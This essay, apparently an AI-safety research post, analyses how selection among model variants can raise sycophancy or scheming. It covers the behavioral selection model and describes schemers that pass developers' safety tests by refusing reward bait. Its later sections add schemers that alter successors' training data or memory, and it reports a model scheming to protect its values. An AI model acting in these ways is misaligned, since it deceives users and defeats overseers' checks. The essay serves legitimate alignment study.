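No percentile exceeds 1, which gives the Np bound again. If the trait is unrelated to the score, U is equally likely to take any value, so the average is 1/N and the probability is p.

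The table applies this to 27 variants whose other qualities give their true scores a standard deviation of five points. In the middle columns, the trait adds five points to a variant's true score.

| Share of variants with the trait | Winner has it: trait unrelated to score | Trait adds 5 points, 1,000 votes each | Trait adds 5 points, perfect measurement | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0005% | 0.0027% |
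| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 62% | 99.8% |

With noisy votes, even a helpful trait only about doubles in frequency when it starts out rare.

The formula depends on how often the trait occurs among top scorers, so the average score of variants with the trait can be misleading. Suppose variants with a rare trait have measured scores that average half a standard deviation below the rest, but with twice the standard deviation. In a pool of 27, the trait would be about three times as common among winners as among variants in general.

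An older result gives the same bound for a *quantilizer*, a related procedure that picks at random from the top share q of its options. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that this makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it would be in a random pick from all the options. Setting q = 1/N gives a factor of N. The argument extends to hidden harm of any size. If a random variant does k harm on average that the score misses, the winner does at most Nk on average.

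The Np bound holds even if the variants are not independent, but overlap between them usually makes the actual probability lower. If the trait comes from data that all 27 variants share, either all of them have it or none do, so the winner has it with probability p, whatever the voters prefer.

### Traits that vary by degree

Most variants are sycophantic to some degree, so for sycophancy we need to know how far the average level moves. Let r be the correlation between the trait and true quality across the pool, and measure everything in standard deviations from the pool's average. A variant with a measured score of s has an expected true quality of ρs, because noise accounts for the rest. A variant with a true quality of q has an expected trait level of rq. If the noise is unrelated to the trait, we can combine the two steps, and a measured score of s implies an expected trait level of rρs.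 The winner's measured score averages i, the expected lead of the best of N, so

shift in the trait = r · ρ · i standard deviations

Breeders call this the *correlated response*. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* calculates it the same way, multiplying selection intensity by the accuracy of the measurements and the genetic correlation between the two traits. *Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits* uses a version of the equation to predict how breeding cattle for lower methane emissions would change their appetite and growth.

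In the earlier pool of 27 variants, with a five-point spread and 1,000 votes each, the expected lead i is 2.0 and ρ is 0.41. A trait with a correlation of 0.2 therefore shifts by 0.2 × 0.41 × 2.0, or 0.16 standard deviations, which moves its expected level from the middle of the pool to about the 57th percentile. With perfect measurement, the shift would be 0.4 standard deviations, to about the 66th percentile.

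The number of bits grows with the square of the shift, so selection applies only r² times as many bits to the trait as to quality. With r at 0.2, that is 4%, so the round applies 0.5 bits to quality and 0.02 bits to the trait.

The effect of repeated rounds can add up if each new pool inherits the trait from the last winner. Over 12 rounds of ten variants, with the same noise and fresh variation each time, selection would shift the trait by 12 × 0.2 × 0.41 × 1.54, or about 1.5 standard deviations. But an unscored trait also changes by chance, because each winner differs from its predecessor by roughly one standard deviation, up or down. After 12 rounds, these random changes add up to a total with a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5. The trait would end up higher than it started about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if it were unrelated to quality. A year of weak selection therefore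 makes the direction of the change somewhat predictable, but chance still accounts for most of its size.

### Do users favour sycophancy?

For sycophancy, r is probably positive, but its size depends on how sycophantic the variants already are. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality on average than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more.

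People also choose sycophantic models when they can compare them with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 participants talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic system was picked by 54.6%, against the 33% expected by chance. If we treat the other two as equally popular, this is a lead of about 150 Elo points over each.

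A lead that large would far exceed a five-point spread among variants. If voters reacted as strongly on Arena, a difference in sycophancy among variants of less than 1% of the gap between these systems would be enough for r to reach 0.2. But Arena's users often make requests for code or facts, which give a model less opportunity to flatter them, so the effect there is probably much weaker.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that extra sycophancy may stop raising users' ratings. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and assigned each of about 400 people to one version, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, an "objective" version was 81.9% accurate, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic version. Yet participants found the objective version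 less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. They rated the sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test.

With about 50 people per version in each task, the study could easily have missed a small advantage for the sycophantic versions. Each person also saw only one version, as in an A/B rollout, whereas the 500 participants in the other experiment compared systems, which is closer to what Arena's voters do. The two experiments suggest that user feedback mainly penalizes variants that are less sycophantic than usual. A developer trying to reduce sycophancy could therefore see its least sycophantic variants lose.

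Sycophancy is also common before any selection among finished models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on human preferences. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, agreement with users' opinions rose much more, from 81.8% to 93.5%, during a final stage of RL on tasks with checkable answers. Training can therefore change an unscored trait a good deal even when the reward has no obvious connection to it.

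Sycophancy is so common that selection can change it without a rare variant. How much selection can change it depends on how much the variants differ in sycophancy, as they apparently did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

Audience approval can favour deception too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, then trained them on the messages that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% as the model's win rate rose by 7.5 percentage points. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Because El and Zou used gradient training, their results are evidence about the sign of r but not about how far a few bits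 of selection could move the trait.

### The behavioral selection model

No one has made a comparable measurement of r for scheming, so the discussion relies on theory. A 2025 essay sets out the *behavioral selection model*, a framework for predicting which motivations an AI will end up with. The framework treats the AI's behaviour as the result of many *cognitive patterns*, computations in the network that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes the training process or the developer to keep the pattern.

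To make a prediction, we draw a causal graph that runs from the AI's actions, through rewards and other consequences, to the influence a pattern has after release. We then ask how far each possible motivation would lead to its own selection. The other ingredient is a prior, which covers everything else that makes a motivation likely, such as what the model learned in pretraining. Three kinds of motivation do especially well in the essay's basic example:

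- *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, selection or something closely tied to them.
- *Schemers* pursue something that being selected makes possible, such as long-term power.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motivations that together lead to high reward.

Choosing among finished models adds another step to the graph, which the essay calls *developer iteration*. Developers check a trained model with tests not used in training, decide whether to deploy it, and adjust the next attempt. These checks can work against motivations that training favoured. For example, a developer could offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks only reward would accept, and the developer could then reject that model.

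A schemer has a reason to refuse, because being rejected would defeat its long-term goal. Developers iterate to select the motivations they intend, but they could end up selecting competent schemers that they can't recognize. Schemers may still fail if they can't tell tests from real use, or if developers can inspect their internal workings well enough.

Such checks can be powerful when they do detect bad motives. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives an example. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an *aligned* model, meaning one with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, half of the models that pass will be aligned:

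(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Only 18% of candidates pass, so passing supplies log₂(1/0.18), or about 2.5, bits of selection. The post argues that using the same test as a training penalty would probably leave the share at 10%, because training could teach misaligned models to pass.

The benefit depends on the starting share of aligned models and the quality of the test. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, the share rises to only 2%. One commenter pointed out that training ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case trying more of them helps less.

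By the same arithmetic, selection can increase the share of schemers. Suppose 1% of variants are schemers and always pass a safety check, while half of the other variants fail because of visible faults. Schemers then make up about 2% of those that pass. If the check rejected 95% of the others, schemers would make up about 17%. A stricter test makes the problem worse if it rejects only variants that aren't schemers, and it helps only if schemers fail it more often than other variants do.

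### The case that selection adds little

The main argument against selection as a source of scheming is that selection can't create the disposition. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimizing for a score can amplify an existing bias toward sycophantic answers but can't create one. Scheming seems to require several things at once, including a long-term goal, an understanding of the model's own situation, and a plan to behave well until it has more power. If one variant in a million has this combination, the chance that the winner of a round of 27 variants has it is at most 27 in a million.

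If the disposition has to appear all at once, more rounds make it more likely to appear only in proportion to the number of variants they add. Twelve rounds of ten variants involve 120 variants, so the chance that any of them has a one-in-a-million trait is at most 0.012%. The 40 bits of selection that those rounds could supply do not change this limit. Those bits could help produce the trait only if it were built in stages and each stage helped a variant win.

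If Carlsmith's made-up ratio were reversed, so that schemers were the rare kind at one in 2^100, choosing the best of 27 could make them no more common than about one in 2^95.

A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread* makes a related argument about AI systems with long-term memory, where selection could act on the notes a model leaves for later copies of itself. The commenter argues that training should already have produced any disposition this selection could favour, since RL has far more bits to work with, and expects the selection to be "less intense and more benign than RL". If training has not produced power-seeking, the commenter thinks it is very unlikely to arise later, and expects faults already seen in training, such as low-quality work, to spread first. The commenter also notes that selecting for success over six months would favour long-term goals most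 directly but allow only a couple of rounds a year.

These arguments assume that p is very small and that a partly formed scheming disposition doesn't raise the score. They are strongest when little carries over between rounds, such as when a developer starts each major model from a new base. Even perfect inheritance would make little difference if the trait never appeared.

### The case that selection could matter

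The opposing argument assumes a higher p. A trait that 1% of variants have needs only log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, to become nearly certain, if all of those bits act on it. A trait that 20% have needs 2.3 bits. Pretraining may also leave a disposition almost in place, so that a small difference between variants brings it out, much as 13 parameters were enough to improve a model's mathematics. The essay on the behavioral selection model mentions Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model that in some contexts, though rarely, schemed to protect values such as animal welfare.

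This argument works only if the trait also helps a variant win. A schemer that wants to be released has a reason to please voters and pass tests, but that motive alone doesn't make r positive, because an honest model may try just as hard to give good answers. A schemer gains an advantage if it also flatters users, exploits weaknesses in the metrics or hides faults that other variants reveal. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on misalignment detectors, notes that very few things have exactly zero correlation with alignment. The correlation between scores and scheming probably isn't exactly zero either, but it could be positive or negative.

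Inheritance matters most for traits that nobody measures. If such a trait can grow by degrees and carries over between rounds, a correlation of 0.2 with the measured score can shift it by 1.5 standard deviations in a year. If the trait is either present or absent, and each variant has a 1% chance of having it, there is a 70% chance that at least one of 120 variants does. The trait could then persist as long as the variants that carry it keep winning and further training does not remove it.

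A schemer might help itself persist. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread* argues that a model with long-term goals has a reason to influence its successors, for example by leaving notes in a shared memory or covertly altering their training data. A disposition that was rare at release could then become common even if it didn't win the model more votes. The post calls this risk speculative and reports no clear example. It adds that a developer can reset the model to its state at release. This would remove anything that had spread through memory, but not a disposition that the selected variant already had.
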